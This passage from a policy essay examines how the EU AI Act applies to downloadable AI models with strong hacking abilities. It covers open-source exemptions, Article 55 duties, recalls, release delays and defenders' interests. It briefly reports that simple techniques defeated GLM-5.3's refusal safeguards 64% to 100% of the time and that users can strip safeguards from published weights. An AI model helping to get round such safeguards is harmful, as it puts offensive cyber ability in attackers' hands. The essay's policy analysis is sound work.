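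The newest closed models are still ahead of open ones. Kimi and Mythos 5 both failed to take over AISI's hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027. Restricting the newest closed models therefore still temporarily denies attackers some abilities that they can't get from open models.

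### Why open models lose their exemptions

Under the AI Act, providers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to write technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All of these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions are based on the assumption that outsiders can examine a model if its parameters and design are public.

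A downloadable model qualifies for the exemptions only if its licence lets people freely use, change and share it. Willison (2026) notes that Kimi K3's licence requires some users to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, and that Moonshot calls the model "open weight", not open source. Requiring a separate agreement like this probably rules out the exemptions under the Commission's guidelines.

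A provider loses the AI Act's open-source exemptions if its model poses systemic risk. Publishing the parameters makes a model easier to study, but it doesn't make it worse at hacking, and it lets users remove the safeguards. If a Moonshot model posed systemic risk, Moonshot would have the same duty to reduce that risk under Article 55 as Anthropic, but it couldn't rely on vetting or classifiers because users can run the model themselves. Training the model to refuse isn't much help either. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI had a similar result with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of its tests.

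The provider therefore has to reduce the risk before publication. Moonshot tried this by removing hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber test, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It failed twice as often as that version, but still outperformed its predecessor and matched Mythos 5.

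Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners, then published its parameters about three weeks later, a delay that gave defenders little time. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI who believed no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

If a model's risk is acceptable only when its users are vetted, its provider can't publish the parameters in the EU without breaching Article 55 of the AI Act. The Act therefore in effect forbids open release of such a model, though it contains no explicit ban.

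That depends on the model counting as one with systemic risk, and an open model might not. The Act's test is whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and a model five months behind may fall short, however dangerous it is. The presumption based on training computation may not catch it either. A common estimate of that computation multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token and by the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 3 trillion parameters that uses only 50 billion for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold of 10^25. The Commission itself would then have to designate the model, preferably before the provider published it.

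### What a recall order could reach

The Commission can request a recall under Article 93. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as a measure that aims to get the system back from its users, take it out of service or disable it. A provider can't do any of these to a copy of a model that someone else has downloaded, but it could delete the model from its own download pages, ask other sites to do the same, and stop selling access in the EU.

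A recall order would still have some effect, because few people can run the largest models themselves. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters needs 1.5 terabytes of memory, or about 19 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most users rent the model from a hosting company instead. By 27 July, seven companies were already offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests between models. If hosts in Europe dropped a recalled model, a small-time criminal would have to find a host elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service would barely be affected, and European defenders who rented the model would lose it first, because they would obey the order.

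DeepSeek's case suggests that even this would be hard to achieve. CEPS counts investigations in 13 jurisdictions after the Chinese company's launch in January 2025. Italy banned its app within 72 hours, but people could still download the model's parameters, including from Hugging Face. Italy acted over personal data, before the AI Act's duties for these models applied, so the case doesn't test the Act. But it shows that an authority can remove a service quickly while the model remains available.

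The Act also covers foreign providers that supply the EU, but a fine only works if the Commission can enforce it. A company that only gives its model away has almost nothing to lose, unlike one that earns some income from selling access or licences to European customers.

### Acting before publication

Because few measures work after a downloadable model is released, the House of Commons committee recommended stronger safeguards for irreversible releases in particular. This is sensible because Anthropic can add a classifier the next day if it misjudges Fable 5, but Moonshot can't correct a mistake in a file that thousands of people have copied.

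*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, suggests that developers release models in tiers, and only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have failed this standard, given its results in AISI's tests.

A simple safeguard would be a minimum period between offering a model online and publishing its parameters. Moonshot already waits a short time. It released Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July, and the British and American institutes reported their results on 23 July. The wait for K3.1 Pro was also about eleven days, but AISI published its results on 8 December, more than a month after the parameters came out. A required wait of two or three months would give testers time to finish and defenders some warning.

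Britain could hardly impose this on a company in Beijing, as it could on Google DeepMind, but the Chinese government could. China has proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. The draft may not cover general-purpose models or published parameters, and EU and UK export law mostly exempts the latter. If the Chinese rules did cover them, they could stop more releases of dangerous models than any European rule, but they could also cut off future open models that European defenders want.

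CEPS proposes making the existing rules enforceable in the months before open models catch up. It wants the AI Office to be able to test offensive cyber abilities itself instead of relying on what developers report. It would also place duties on the platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, because the files pass through them.

In-house testing would help regardless of what happens to open models. Duties on platforms are less certain to help. Most people download from large sites, which would probably comply, but CEPS itself acknowledges that files also spread through mirrors and torrents. CEPS also argues that the EU needs hardly any new law, but requiring platforms to check or withhold models would probably need some.

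### Whether the delay helps defenders

Fasano and colleagues argue that restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start before attackers had anything similar. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thinks that open models have made the argument over access pointless. He agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the US and the UK, that organisations should prepare for attackers with these abilities.

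Critics add that restrictions mainly hurt European defenders, who are admitted to few access programmes and rely on open models, while attackers simply wait. CEPS notes that European companies, public agencies and researchers depend on open models and the sites that host them. The European Commission accepts that open-source AI can already strengthen the EU's defences. An organisation can run such a model without sending its data to anyone, and no provider or foreign government can switch it off, whereas Fable 5 was switched off in June. A hospital can therefore depend on the model, although the same irreversibility makes publishing it dangerous.

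Open models are also useful for finding flaws. Z.ai launched a scanning service alongside GLM-5.3, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests the model could give companies a cheaper way to find bugs. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, all eight models that AISLE tested found a memory bug in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, though AISLE had given them the relevant code.

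These are good arguments against banning open models, but weaker ones against vetting the users of closed models, which leaves open models available. Vetting makes a rejected European hospital wait about five months for a comparable model, but most attackers have to wait too. Meanwhile, the vetted organisations repair browsers and operating systems that the hospital also uses, and it benefits once it installs those repairs. The hospital's custom software doesn't benefit, because no Glasswing member is likely to scan it.

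Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its parameters were released. This is some evidence that the danger was overstated, but attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no records with a provider, so investigators may never learn which model they used.

The value of a delay depends mostly on how fast people repair the flaws that the restricted model finds. Suppose defenders have six months and repair flaws at a steady rate. The table shows the share they would have repaired by the end, counting a flaw as repaired only when the software's users have installed the fix.

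| Time to repair half the flaws | If they found every flaw on the first day | If they found flaws evenly over six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | 76% |
| 3 months | 75% | 46% |
| 6 months | 50% | 28% |
| 12 months | 29% | 15% |

Six months would be enough to remove most of the danger from these flaws if they were repaired at the fastest rate. At the slowest rate, most of the flaws would still be open when attackers got a comparable model, and some of the published fixes would help attackers find them.

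To find out which row is closest, researchers would need to know when the model found each flaw, when the maintainer confirmed it and released a fix, and when most users installed the fix. The figures for Glasswing, Claude Security and the British government's pilots are mostly totals of flaws found or patched, and none shows how long a typical repair took. Anthropic said in June that verification and patching had become the bottleneck, which suggests that many repairs were slow.

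Researchers would also need to know which of these flaws attackers could have found anyway. They could test this by running GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the unrepaired code. Each flaw that these models found and that users had fixed by the time the parameters came out would count in favour of the delay.
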